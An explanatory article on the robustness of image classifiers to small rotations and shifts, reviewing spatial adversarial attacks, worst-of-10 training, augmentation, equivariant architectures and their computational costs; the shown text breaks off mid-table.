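# Geometric robustness in vision models: equivariant architectures, spatial augmentation and spatial adversarial training compared

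## Small rotations and shifts: definitions and measures

Geometric robustness is the ability of an image-recognition model to keep its accuracy when the picture turns or moves within the frame. Most experiments on it concern classifiers, neural networks that give each image one label from a fixed list. The list has ten labels for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, and a thousand for ImageNet, a much larger collection. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image. Others are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. A person still recognizes a dog in a photograph tilted by ten degrees, but an otherwise accurate network may output a different label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, reports such errors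 for turns of at most 30° combined with shifts of about a tenth of the image's width.

### Turning a grid of pixels

Take the centre of the image as the point (0, 0). Engstrom and colleagues turn the image about that point by an angle θ and then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

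Three numbers define the whole transformation. The allowed shift was 3 pixels in each direction on CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, where the images were 299 pixels wide.

A rotation of θ = 10° with no shift moves the pixel at (12, 0), twelve steps to the right of the centre, to (12 cos 10°, 12 sin 10°), or about (11.82, 2.08), where the grid has no pixel. A 90° rotation would move it to (0, 12), which is exactly on the grid. Much of the difference between 90° rotations and small ones comes from whether pixels land on the grid.

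Software gets round the gap by working backwards. For each pixel of the new image it applies the inverse transformation and reads the old image at the resulting point, a procedure that Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, built into a network layer. The new pixel at (12, 0) takes its value from the neighbourhood of (11.82, −2.08) in the old image. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which is (12, −2). Bilinear interpolation mixes the four surrounding pixels. For a source point (x, y), the pixel at (m, n) gets the weight

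max(0, 1 − |x − m|) × max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

which here comes to 0.749 for (12, −2), 0.167 for (11, −2), 0.069 for (12, −3) and 0.015 for (11, −3). If (12, −2) was a lone white pixel on black, with the value 255, the new pixel has the value 191. The turn has also blurred the picture.

So a rotation test partly measures how well a network copes with blur from interpolation. *Harmformer* (2024) describes a network designed to handle every angle equally well, but its accuracy on handwritten digits still peaked at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the angles that need no interpolation. The choice of interpolation scheme also matters. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 to withstand rotations and measured the share of images it classified correctly at all 360 whole-degree rotations. The share was 50.2% with bilinear interpolation, which they had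 also used in training, and 37.0% with nearest-neighbour interpolation. In some of their other set-ups, the gap exceeded 20 percentage points. They suspect that interpolation artefacts are much more common in artificial tests than in photographs of turned objects, because a camera samples the scene only once. If they are right, accuracies on digitally rotated images understate how well the same network would cope with a tilted camera.

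Rotating a square image inside its own frame also leaves empty triangles at the corners, covering about 7% of the area at 10° and about 15% at 30°. The usual remedy is to fill them with black pixels (zero padding) or a mirror image of the picture's edge (reflection padding). *TSS* (2020), a method for certifying robustness, blackens every pixel further from the centre than half the shorter side. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) applies a similar circular crop in both training and testing, because corner artefacts had themselves lowered accuracy. The crop removes about a fifth of a square image. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with one kind of padding and tested with the other. They also placed the images on a larger black canvas so that rotation cut nothing off. The networks still failed, so missing corners do not explain the weakness.

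### Invariance, equivariance and groups

Write x for an image, T_g x for the same image after a transformation g, and f for a network or one of its layers. The function f is invariant to g if

f(T_g x) = f(x)

for every image x. This is the natural demand on a final label: a tilted dog is a dog. Equivariance is the looser condition

f(T_g x) = T′_g f(x)

where T′_g is a known transformation of the output. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, gloss it as an exchange of order: transforming the image and then computing the features gives the same result as computing the features and then transforming them. T′_g need not resemble T_g. If it does nothing at all, the equation reduces to invariance.

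Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. If the image moves two pixels to the right, the filter's responses do too, except near the image borders. Coarse downsampling later in the network disrupts this through aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling fine detail too sparsely. A filter that responds to vertical edges will not respond the same way after a quarter turn makes those edges horizontal.

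Cohen and Welling argue that a network with invariant features cannot determine whether those features are in the right spatial configuration. For example, if an early layer detected two eyes and a mouth but discarded their positions and orientations, its output would be the same for a face and a scrambled face. Designers therefore tend to keep the inner layers equivariant and impose invariance near the end, by averaging or taking the maximum over possible poses. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* measures how well a layer satisfies the equivariance equation by computing both sides separately and taking the mean squared difference, which is zero for an exactly equivariant layer.

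Groups are the mathematical basis of built-in symmetry. A group is a set of transformations that includes the identity, which changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each member. Applying any two members in succession must also give a member of the set. The formal definition, given for instance in *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025), adds associativity, which always holds for transformations. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group; for example, 180° followed by 270° is 450°, which is the same as 90°. Adding mirror reflections gives the eight symmetries of a square, called the octic group. Cohen and Welling combine the four rotations with shifts by whole pixels, which also gives a group.

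The set of rotations up to 30° in either direction is not a group. It contains the 0° rotation and the inverse of each rotation, but two 20° rotations combine to make a 40° rotation, which is outside the set. If a network is exactly invariant to rotations up to 30° for every image, it must therefore be invariant to all rotations. Its output for an upright 6 would equal its output for a 6 rotated by 30°, which would equal its output for a 6 rotated by 60°, and so on up to 180°, where the 6 has become a 9.

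Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, require the output to stay constant only on a "transformation set", the modestly tilted and shifted versions of one image that could plausibly occur in the data. They observe that large rotations, such as an upside-down tower, rarely occur in nature. Rotating an image through a full group gives the same set of images from any starting version, but with a limit of 30° the set depends on the starting version. A search from an upright picture covers −30° to 30°, while one from a copy already tilted by 20° covers −10° to 50° relative to the upright picture. A photograph's original tilt is unknown, so in practice they search a symmetric range around the image in the dataset.

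By definition, an equivariance guarantee covers only the transformations in the network's group. A network that is exactly equivariant to quarter turns satisfies the equation for g = 90°, but a 10° turn is outside its group, so the network's response to that turn has to be measured experimentally.

### Natural, average-case and grid accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the model classifies correctly. Average-case accuracy is the same share after each image has undergone one random transformation from the allowed range. Grid accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation in a fixed grid. Engstrom et al. and Yang et al. both use a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, which gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of every image.

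These measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose the grid consists of 31 angles, from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°, and a model misclassifies each image at exactly one nonzero angle. Its natural accuracy is 100% and its average-case accuracy is 30/31, or 96.8%, but its grid accuracy is 0% because it classifies no image correctly at all 31 angles. A second model that misclassifies the same 3.2% or so of images at every angle, and classifies the rest correctly at every angle, has the same average-case accuracy but a grid accuracy of 96.8%.

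Average-case accuracy is the relevant measure when a photographer holds the camera slightly crooked, because the tilt is unrelated to the model's weaknesses. A camera fixed to a wall at 7° always has the same tilt, so the sensible test is at 7°. Grid accuracy matters when an attacker chooses the angle. The attacker only needs to be able to submit pictures and read the labels, without access to the model's internal workings. In the toy case, even ten random tries would find the bad angle for about 28% of the images. Grid accuracy can also matter without an attacker, for example when an object turns slowly in front of a camera and a single wrong label would do harm.

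A grid still leaves gaps between its points, so grid accuracy is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 7,500 transformations per image to check how loose this bound was, and accuracy fell only slightly. Worst-case figures from different papers may cover different transformations. Gandikota and colleagues tested rotations over the full circle in steps of 1°, without shifts, so their "worst-case" accuracy cannot be compared with a grid accuracy for ±30° and ±3 pixels.

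### Pixel attacks and adversarial training

Research on deliberately misleading images began mostly with another kind of change. A pixel attack leaves the geometry alone and alters the pixel values slightly, usually under a limit such as

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no value in the altered image x′ may differ from the original by more than ε. The standard method uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The attacker calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes it, trims any excess over ε, and repeats. Ordinary adversarial training feeds the resulting images, with their correct labels, back to the network as training examples.

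A limit on pixel changes does not cover small movements of the image. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value from one extreme to the other, though a viewer would hardly notice. Small movements also have far fewer parameters to search. A rotation with a shift has three, so a grid search is feasible, whereas a pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, far too many for an exhaustive search.

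Gandikota and colleagues note that training can minimise either the mean or the maximum loss over a set of transformations of each image. Minimising the mean corresponds to random spatial augmentation, which trains the network on randomly rotated, shifted or cropped copies. Minimising the maximum corresponds to spatial adversarial training, which trains the network on whichever of the transformations tried gives the highest loss.

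### Three families of method and what they cost

Training methods change the network's training examples or loss but not its architecture. They include augmentation, adversarial training and invariance regularisation, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for a transformed copy of it. Architectural methods change the layers, either by making them equivariant to a chosen group of transformations or by smoothing the signal before downsampling. Test-time methods either average the predictions for several transformed copies of the input image or use canonicalisation, which estimates the image's orientation or position and undoes the rotation or shift before classification.

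Gandikota and colleagues argue that training alone can never make a model provably invariant, while a suitable construction can. However, their proof for arbitrary rotations treats an image as a continuous function, and they acknowledge that real pixel grids differ greatly from this ideal.

The families also send their bills to different places. Spatial adversarial training multiplies the work of training and leaves inference, the running of the finished network, as cheap as before. Averaging over transformed copies does the reverse. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, warn that no single measure of cost suffices, and five come up repeatedly:

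- Training time is the hours on stated hardware until the network is ready. It depends on the whole recipe, including the learning rate and the optimiser, as well as on the method.
- FLOPs are the floating-point additions and multiplications that one image requires, a theoretical count that does not depend on the machine.
- Throughput is the number of images per second when the hardware processes them in batches.
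- Single-image latency is the time from one image to its result.
- Memory is the peak amount in use, in training or at inference.

Throughput and latency are easy to confuse. If a processor takes one second over a batch of 100 images, throughput is 100 images per second, yet whoever sent the first image has waited a full second. The two can even rank networks differently, as they do in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared three networks for classifying gastrointestinal disease on one Tesla T4 graphics processor:

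| | ResNet50 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 | MobileViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, batches of 32 (images/s) | 337 | 88 | 444 |
| Single-image latency (ms) | 5.4 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| Peak memory, batches of 32 (MB) | 436 | 595 | 512 |
| Training time per pass through the data (s) | 35 | 106 | 30 |
| Training time to the best version (min) | 3.8 | 15.8 | 6.2 |

MobileViT-S, a compact transformer, has the highest throughput, and ResNet50 has the lowest latency. MobileViT-S also gets through the training data faster, but it took longer to reach its best version. The time to reach the best version comes from a single run, whereas the throughput and latency figures are averages over several runs.

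FLOPs are a poor measure of any of these timings because they don't account for memory traffic or how much of the work can run in parallel. In *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (2025), a ViT needing 5.00 billion operations took 1.75 times as long as a CNN needing 4.95 billion. *Quick ViTs* (2025), which uses equivariance to cut the arithmetic in transformers, reports a smaller gain in throughput than in FLOPs.

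The number of trainable parameters is also a misleading measure of how much computation and memory a network needs. This matters for equivariant networks, which reuse the same weights in several orientations. Sharing weights makes the stored model smaller but does not by itself reduce the arithmetic. Dehghani and colleagues point out that, during training, the intermediate results also take up as much memory as they would in a similar network without sharing.

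## The MIT attack test and worst-of-ten training

Engstrom, Tran, Tsipras, Schmidt and Mądry, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched for the rotation and shift that would make ordinary image classifiers fail. They circulated the paper in 2017 as *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, and it appeared under its present title at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. It contains a test, which Yang and colleagues later reused, and a training method, worst-of-10, which is about the simplest form of spatial adversarial training.

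Others had attacked classifiers with geometric transformations before. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computed the distance to the smallest transformation that changes the label, and used it to rank networks by their invariance. ManiFool, the algorithm in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak and colleagues, 2017), also looks for a small transformation that changes the label, by following the gradient from one transformed version of the image to the next. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) moved individual pixels while keeping the overall warp smooth. The MIT group instead fixed a range of plain rotations and shifts and measured how many images a network still classified correctly under every transformation in that range. That result is easier to interpret than a minimum distance for someone deciding whether to use a network.

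### Three ways to look for a bad angle

The grid covers rotations of up to 30° in either direction, in steps of 2°, and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. The five shifts per axis are 0, ±1.5 and ±3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 0, ±12 and ±24 pixels on ImageNet. The resulting 775 versions of each image include the untransformed one, so grid accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy. Testing one network on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes up to 7.75 million runs of the network.

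Engstrom and colleagues compared this exhaustive search with two attacks that need less computation. Their gradient attack starts from a random setting of δu, δv and θ, calculates how the loss changes with each, and adjusts all three to increase it. It takes 200 such steps, each 1% of a parameter's range. This works in principle because bilinear interpolation makes the transformed image a differentiable function of the three numbers. The attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient. The worst-of-k attack, like the grid search, doesn't need the weights. It draws k random settings, runs the network on each and keeps the one with the worst result. With k = 1 it is the average-case test, and as k grows it approaches the grid search.

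They ran all three on a small CNN for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits, and on residual networks (CNNs with shortcuts between layers) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the standard models' accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet figures count only the network's first guess.

| Dataset | Natural | One random draw | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
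| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

The MNIST row has the widest gap between average and worst case. A random transformation lowers accuracy by five points, while the worst grid point for each image lowers it by 73. Most of these failures occur in small parts of the grid. About three-quarters of the digits that the network classifies correctly when untransformed fail at one or more grid points, but only about 10% of them fail at a fifth or more of the grid. Ten random draws have an 89% chance of catching an image that fails at a fifth of the grid. The chance is only about 10% for an image that fails at one grid point in a hundred, which is why worst-of-10 misses so many MNIST failures.

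On CIFAR-10 the bad regions are larger, and ten draws bring accuracy down to 20.13%. If every image were equally fragile, with a 39% chance of failing at each draw, only 0.7% of images would survive ten draws. Far more survive, so fragility must vary between images. Some fail at almost any setting and others at very few, though nearly all fail for at least one setting.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. The standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 24.71% with the 31 angles alone and to 66.17% with the 25 shifts alone. For ImageNet, the figures were 44.98% and 60.42%. Combining rotations and shifts reduced accuracy further on both datasets, because the models classified many images correctly under every pure rotation and every pure shift in the grid but misclassified them under some combination of the two.

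### Why following the gradient fails

Engstrom and colleagues describe the gradient attack as better than random choice, which was true on MNIST. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, however, 200 steps of the attack, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, left accuracy at 62.69%, slightly above the 60.93% under a single random draw. A researcher who had tested this network with the gradient attack alone, as would have been normal for pixel attacks, would have reported only a moderate weakness when the network was almost totally vulnerable.

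The reason is the shape of the loss. For a few random images, the group plotted the loss against horizontal shift and rotation and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose an image's loss rises a little around 4°, falls again, and then climbs steeply to a misclassification at 17°. A search that starts at 2° and always moves uphill will stop at 4°, where the network still gives the right label. Random draws don't get stuck this way, because each one is independent of the last. The MNIST plots had fewer low peaks, but they had wide flat areas where the gradient gives almost no direction.

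Earlier work on pixel attacks had found that uphill steps reliably end at a high loss, even though a neural network's loss isn't concave in the pixels either. Roughness alone therefore can't explain the whole difference between pixel and spatial attacks. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that roughness defeats spatial attacks because the search has so few parameters. Intuitively, a point traps the search only if it is a peak in every direction. With 3,072 pixel values to adjust, at least one direction usually still leads up, which is less likely with only three parameters. Bilinear interpolation probably adds to the problem, since its gradient describes the effect of moving a fraction of a pixel and has little bearing on a turn of 15°.

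Gradients can still be useful for geometric attacks. ManiFool relies on them, and *Geometric robustness of deep networks* reports that adversarial training with ManiFool's examples improved robustness to both worst-case and random transformations. But ManiFool's task is easier than finding the worst point inside a fixed box, because it only has to find a nearby transformation that changes the label, and it can keep going until it does.

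For each model, the MIT group marked which rotation angles caused errors on 50 random images. The bad angles formed scattered intervals with good angles between them, so a network can be right at 30° and wrong at 12°. Testing only the extremes of the range therefore doesn't show whether a network handles the smaller rotations inside it.

### Training on the worst of ten

If the grid search finds the worst case, the natural defence is to run it during training and train on what it finds. That would need 775 forward passes per image at every step, which would multiply the cost of training by several hundred. Gradient search is cheaper but, as above, misses the bad angles. Engstrom and colleagues settled on worst-of-10 as a coarse approximation. For each training image, one step goes as follows:

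1. Draw ten settings of (δu, δv, θ) uniformly at random from the allowed range.
2. Make the ten transformed copies, filling any empty area with black.
3. Run the network, with its current weights, on all ten copies and compute the loss of each against the correct label.
4. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss on that copy with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

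Each time an image reappears in training, the ten draws are new and the network's weights have changed, so the worst copy changes as the network improves. With only one draw (k = 1), the procedure is random spatial augmentation. Ten draws usually miss the maximum of the loss, so the network trains against a somewhat weaker attack than the grid search used in the test. The group expected a more reliable search to improve the results further.

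They estimate that worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as much computation as standard training. A standard step makes one forward and one backward pass, while a worst-of-10 step makes ten forward passes and one backward pass, so the ratio is eleven to two if both kinds of pass take equal computation. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which makes the ratio twelve to three, or a factor of four. The factor is slightly higher if the software has to run the chosen copy forward a second time.

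The group compared worst-of-10 training with several other methods. Standard models were trained with mirror flips and random crops, which already shift the image. A second set was trained without the crops. "Augmented" models were trained on one random rotation and shift per image. Augmentation and worst-of-10 training were also each run with a wider range than the test used, up to ±40° and 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 or 32 pixels on ImageNet. Results are given as percentages.

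| Training | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 average-case | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet natural | ImageNet average-case | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| Standard without random crops | 90.34 | 54.64 | 1.86 | 70.81 | 59.09 | 16.52 |
| Augmented, ±30° | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| Augmented, ±40° | 88.83 | 91.18 | 61.69 | 66.19 | 67.58 | 33.86 |
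| Worst-of-10, ±30° | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |
| Worst-of-10, ±40° | 91.00 | 92.11 | 71.15 | 74.64 | 71.36 | 50.23 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation alone provides most of the improvement, raising grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90% while lowering natural accuracy by 2.6 points. Worst-of-10 training adds another ten points on the grid and recovers half of the lost natural accuracy. It would help little with images from a wall-mounted camera or a careless photographer, because average-case accuracy differs by less than two points between the two methods.

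Training on the wider range slightly improved grid accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered the worst-of-10 model's natural accuracy by 1.5 points and its grid accuracy by 2.5 points, so these results don't support training beyond the expected range as a general rule.

Worst-of-10 training, however, uses four to six times as much computation as plain augmentation, and the table does not show how plain augmentation would perform with an equal compute budget. MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, the published code for these experiments, sets training at 80,000 steps of 128 images, or about 205 passes through the 50,000 training images. At those settings, plain augmentation trains the network on about 205 transformations of each image. Worst-of-10 training evaluates about 2,050 and trains on the hardest one in each set of ten. Its advantage may come partly from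 this wider coverage and partly from the selection of hard cases. Yang and colleagues later added an invariance penalty to the worst-case search.

### The ten missing points on ImageNet

Augmentation lowered natural accuracy on ImageNet from 75.96% to 65.96% and raised accuracy on the grid by only 1.5 points. Worst-of-10 training, which also trains the network on rotated and shifted images, left natural accuracy at 76.14%. Engstrom and colleagues note that augmentation helped less on ImageNet than on the smaller datasets, but they don't explain the ten-point drop in natural accuracy.

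With worst-of-10 training, the same architecture learned to withstand harder examples without losing accuracy on upright images. This counts strongly against explaining the earlier loss by saying that a network that must handle tilted images has less capacity left for upright ones.

A mismatch between training and test images explains part of the pattern. A random draw practically never gives a rotation and shift of exactly zero, so the augmented network trained almost entirely on pictures with black wedges or strips along the edges, which untouched test photographs don't have. The augmented network was better on randomly transformed test images (68.60%) than on natural ones (65.96%). But the mismatch can't be the full explanation, because worst-of-10 training uses the same black-edged pictures, and that network was better on natural images (76.14%) than on transformed ones (73.19%).

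The augmented ImageNet model also did unexpectedly badly on shifts alone. Under the 25 shifts without rotation, its accuracy was 45.72%, compared with 60.42% for the standard model, 61.18% for the worst-of-10 model and 45.17% for the model trained without random crops. Adding random shifts of up to 24 pixels to the standard crops should not make a network worse on such shifts than training with the crops alone. The augmented model's result looks like that of a network trained without the crops. According to the paper, the rotations and shifts were added to standard augmentation. But if this run omitted the crops, the fair baseline would be the model without crops, which scored 70.81% on unmodified images, and augmentation would have lowered accuracy by about five points rather than ten.

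The CIFAR-10 code makes such a slip easy to imagine. According to MadryLab's instructions, the built-in augmentation consists only of mirror flips, and users can reproduce the standard crops by setting the spatial attack to a single random try with small shifts and no rotation. The settings for random rotations go in the same place in the configuration file, so switching them on replaces the crops. This would hardly matter on CIFAR-10, because one small random shift replaces another. But MadryLab published the ImageNet code separately, so the CIFAR-10 settings don't prove what happened there. Also, if the same replacement had applied to the worst-of-10 model, its natural accuracy should have suffered too.

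So the drop remains unexplained. A difference in the training set-up seems to me a likelier cause than augmentation itself, mostly because worst-of-10 training beats random augmentation by 4.6 points in average-case accuracy on ImageNet, even though random augmentation trains directly for that measure. Something other than the choice of copy probably differed between the two runs. If so, the 20-point gap between them in grid accuracy overstates the advantage of worst-of-10 training, and the ten-point gap on CIFAR-10 is the safer estimate.

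### Voting over ten copies

Even a fragile network classifies most transformed copies of an image correctly, and Engstrom and colleagues used this for a second defence, applied at test time. They made ten random copies of each image, each rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, ran the network on all ten and took the most frequent label. If an attacker has chosen an angle that fools the network, most of the copies will be at other angles. The method doesn't change the weights, so it works with any trained network. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the vote.

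| Training | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet natural | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62 → 80.37 | 2.82 → 7.85 | 75.96 → 73.19 | 31.42 → 40.21 |
| Augmented, ±30° | 90.02 → 92.70 | 58.90 → 69.65 | 65.96 → 72.44 | 32.90 → 44.46 |
| Augmented, ±40° | 88.83 → 92.50 | 61.69 → 76.54 | 66.19 → 71.46 | 33.86 → 46.98 |
| Worst-of-10, ±30° | 91.34 → 93.38 | 69.17 → 77.33 | 76.14 → 74.92 | 52.76 → 56.45 |
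| Worst-of-10, ±40° | 91.00 → 93.40 | 71.15 → 81.52 | 74.64 → 73.38 | 50.23 → 56.23 |

Combined with worst-of-10 training, the vote reaches about 82% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid and 56% on the ImageNet grid, the highest worst-case accuracies in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the combination also has higher natural accuracy than the standard model. On ImageNet, it still misclassifies nearly half of the images at some point of the grid.

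Voting needs a network that already classifies rotated images well. The standard CIFAR-10 model lost twelve points of natural accuracy because voting replaced one upright image with ten rotated ones, which the model had not been trained to classify. On MNIST, voting with the standard model even lowered grid accuracy, from 26.02% to 18.80%. Training on a wider range of rotations helps, at least on CIFAR-10. An attacker's 30° rotation and the defender's further 15° can add up to 45°, well outside the range the ±30° models trained on. The augmented ±40° model gains almost 15 points from voting, while its ±30° counterpart gains just under 11.

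Voting raised the augmented ImageNet model's *natural* accuracy by 6.5 points. This fits the mismatch described earlier, since the rotated and shifted copies used in voting resemble the training pictures more than the untouched photograph does. Combining ten predictions must also have helped, because the result is higher than the model's accuracy on single random copies.

Voting runs the network ten times per picture instead of once, for as long as the network is in use. A graphics processor can run the ten copies as one batch, so single-image latency may rise by less than tenfold, but throughput on a busy machine falls by about that factor. On CIFAR-10, the extra computation for robustness can go into either training or inference. The ±40° augmented model, which takes less computation to train, reaches 76.54% with voting, while the ±40° worst-of-10 model reaches 71.15% without it. Worst-of-10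 training adds nine forward passes per training example, and voting adds nine per classified picture. With the published schedule of about 10 million training examples, voting adds more computation than worst-of-10 training after about 10 million pictures. On ImageNet, voting could not replace worst-of-10 training in these results, since it brought the augmented models only to 47%, below the 53% that worst-of-10 training reached without voting.

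A randomised vote also has no guarantee. The same picture can receive different labels on different runs, so an attacker who can submit it repeatedly can keep trying until a set of copies produces the wrong label.

### Black canvases and mirrored edges

Engstrom and colleagues ruled out missing corners as the cause of the failures with a black-canvas control. They used the larger canvas, which measured 64 × 64 pixels for CIFAR-10, in both training and testing.

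With the margin, the standard CIFAR-10 model had a natural accuracy of 91.81% and a grid accuracy of 6.55%, hardly better than the 2.80% without it. On ImageNet, the margin reduced grid accuracy from 31.42% to 15.38%. Under shifts alone, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy rose from 66.17% to 83.38%, so content lost at the edges accounted for a good part of its trouble with shifts. But under rotations alone, its accuracy fell from 24.71% to 12.44%.

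The most striking result of the control came from the ImageNet model trained without random crops, which classified only 8.87% of images correctly under all 25 shifts. Lost content and blur can't explain this, because the shifts push nothing out of the frame and moving an image by 12 or 24 whole pixels requires no interpolation. During training, the picture was always in the same place on its canvas, and the network evidently came to depend on that. Using convolutions is therefore not enough to make a network invariant to shifts.

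Augmentation also helped greatly on the black canvas, raising grid accuracy to 63.64% on CIFAR-10 and 28.51% on ImageNet. But the ±40° version for ImageNet had a natural accuracy of only 49.20%, against 57.69% on randomly transformed images. This is the paper's largest gap in favour of transformed images over upright, centred ones, and the paper doesn't explain it either.

The padding experiment tested whether augmented networks learn to cope with rotation or with rotation *plus black corners*. The group trained CIFAR-10 models with either black or mirrored filling and tested each on both:

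| Filling used in training | Natural | Grid, black filling | Grid, mirrored filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.25 | 59.87 | 40.55 |
| Mirrored | 92.25 | 41.46 | 53.95 |
| Random choice of the two | 91.80 | 56.95 | 52.60 |

Testing with a different edge filling from the one used in training lowers accuracy by 12 to 19 points, roughly as much as worst-of-10 training raises it. Some of the apparent geometric robustness is therefore familiarity with one way of filling the edges, and camera images match neither way because real scenery continues beyond the frame. Mixing the two fillings in training removes most of this dependence but lowers grid accuracy by one to three points. Training with mirrored filling also left natural accuracy two points higher than training with black filling, which again suggests that black edges in training make unaltered images unfamiliar. The standard model's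 grid accuracy is 8.08% in this experiment and 2.80% in the main one, so the two searches were probably not identical and only comparisons within the table are safe.

### Networks trained against pixel attacks

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial training with pixel attacks also protects models against the grid. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model had a grid accuracy of 6.02%, compared with 2.80% for the standard model, but its natural accuracy was only 80.21% and its average-case accuracy was also lower. On MNIST, the adversarially trained model's grid accuracy was 1.20%, far below the standard model's 26.02%. With shifts alone, its accuracy was 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard model. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet model because nobody could train one efficiently and reliably at the time.

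The MIT researchers also combined the two attacks, rotating and shifting each image before changing its pixels within a limit. The combined drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate drops. They conclude that the two weaknesses are separate. Training against pixel attacks is therefore no substitute for training on rotations and shifts.

### The age of the results

These percentages all come from old networks. ResNet-50, the ImageNet model in the test, dates from 2015, and many current backbones (the general-purpose networks that developers build on) are vision transformers trained on far more data. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full ±30° grid on backbones from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the attack would still cut their ImageNet accuracy by more than half.

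The nearest modern equivalent is *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), which measures worst-case accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer designed to avoid aliasing and for several others, including Swin, CvT and XCiT. One of its tests moves the cropping window across a larger photograph, so the edge fills with real scenery instead of a black strip. Another shifts the image by sixths of a pixel with bilinear interpolation. The alias-free network did best in both. The cropping test is closer to a moving camera than anything in the 2017 paper, but *Alias-Free ViT* doesn't test rotations, which were harder than shifts in the 2017 paper.

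## Random spatial augmentation on ImageNet

Most networks trained on ImageNet get some spatial augmentation because the standard recipe crops each photograph at random. In the MIT experiments, leaving out these crops almost halved the ImageNet model's grid accuracy. A random crop changes both the size and the position of an object. At Facebook AI Research, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) separated these two changes in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* to find out which one helps. They also asked how much of a trained network's invariance comes from augmentation, and how much from its architecture or the photographs themselves.

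### From photograph to training example

An augmentation pipeline is the series of random changes that software makes to an image each time it loads the image for training. A pipeline with all the usual spatial steps runs as follows:

1. Random resized crop: draw a share s of the image's area, by default between 8% and 100%, and an aspect ratio r. From an image of W × H pixels, cut a rectangle measuring √(sWHr) by √(sWH/r) at a random position, and resize it to 224 × 224.
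2. Flip: mirror the result left to right with a probability of one half.
3. Affine rotation and shift: draw an angle and two shifts from the chosen range, and resample the picture by interpolation.
4. Automated policy: apply further operations, such as shearing or a change of contrast, at varying strengths.
5. Pass the picture to the network with its original label.

Each epoch applies a new random transformation to every photograph, so a network trained for 150 epochs, as in this study, trains on 150 versions of each one.

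AutoAugment (2019) uses reinforcement learning to search for the pairs of operations that most improve accuracy. RandAugment, a successor, drops the search and applies a fixed number of operations chosen at random from a list, all at the same strength, so the user has only two numbers to tune. Both include rotations and shifts, but their designers tuned them for accuracy on ordinary test images, so they may not give the best robustness to rotation.

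Rotating the whole photograph before cropping near the centre avoids the empty corners left by rotating after the crop. For a square photograph rotated by an angle θ, the largest upright central square without empty corners has a side 1/(cos θ + sin θ) times the original, which is 86% at 10° and 73% at 30°. Software can also combine the crop, rotation and shift into one transformation, so that it interpolates, and blurs, the image only once.

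### Size and position

In a random resized crop, the crop's size limits where it can be placed. With s = 0.25, a square crop from a 400 × 400 photograph measures 200 × 200 pixels, and its left edge can lie anywhere within a 200-pixel range. After resizing, objects appear twice as wide as they would in the full picture. With s = 1, a square crop covers the whole photograph and cannot move.

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, with several partial versions of this crop. They ran each version five times and tested the networks on centrally cropped validation images without augmentation.

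| Augmentation in training | Natural accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.49 | – |
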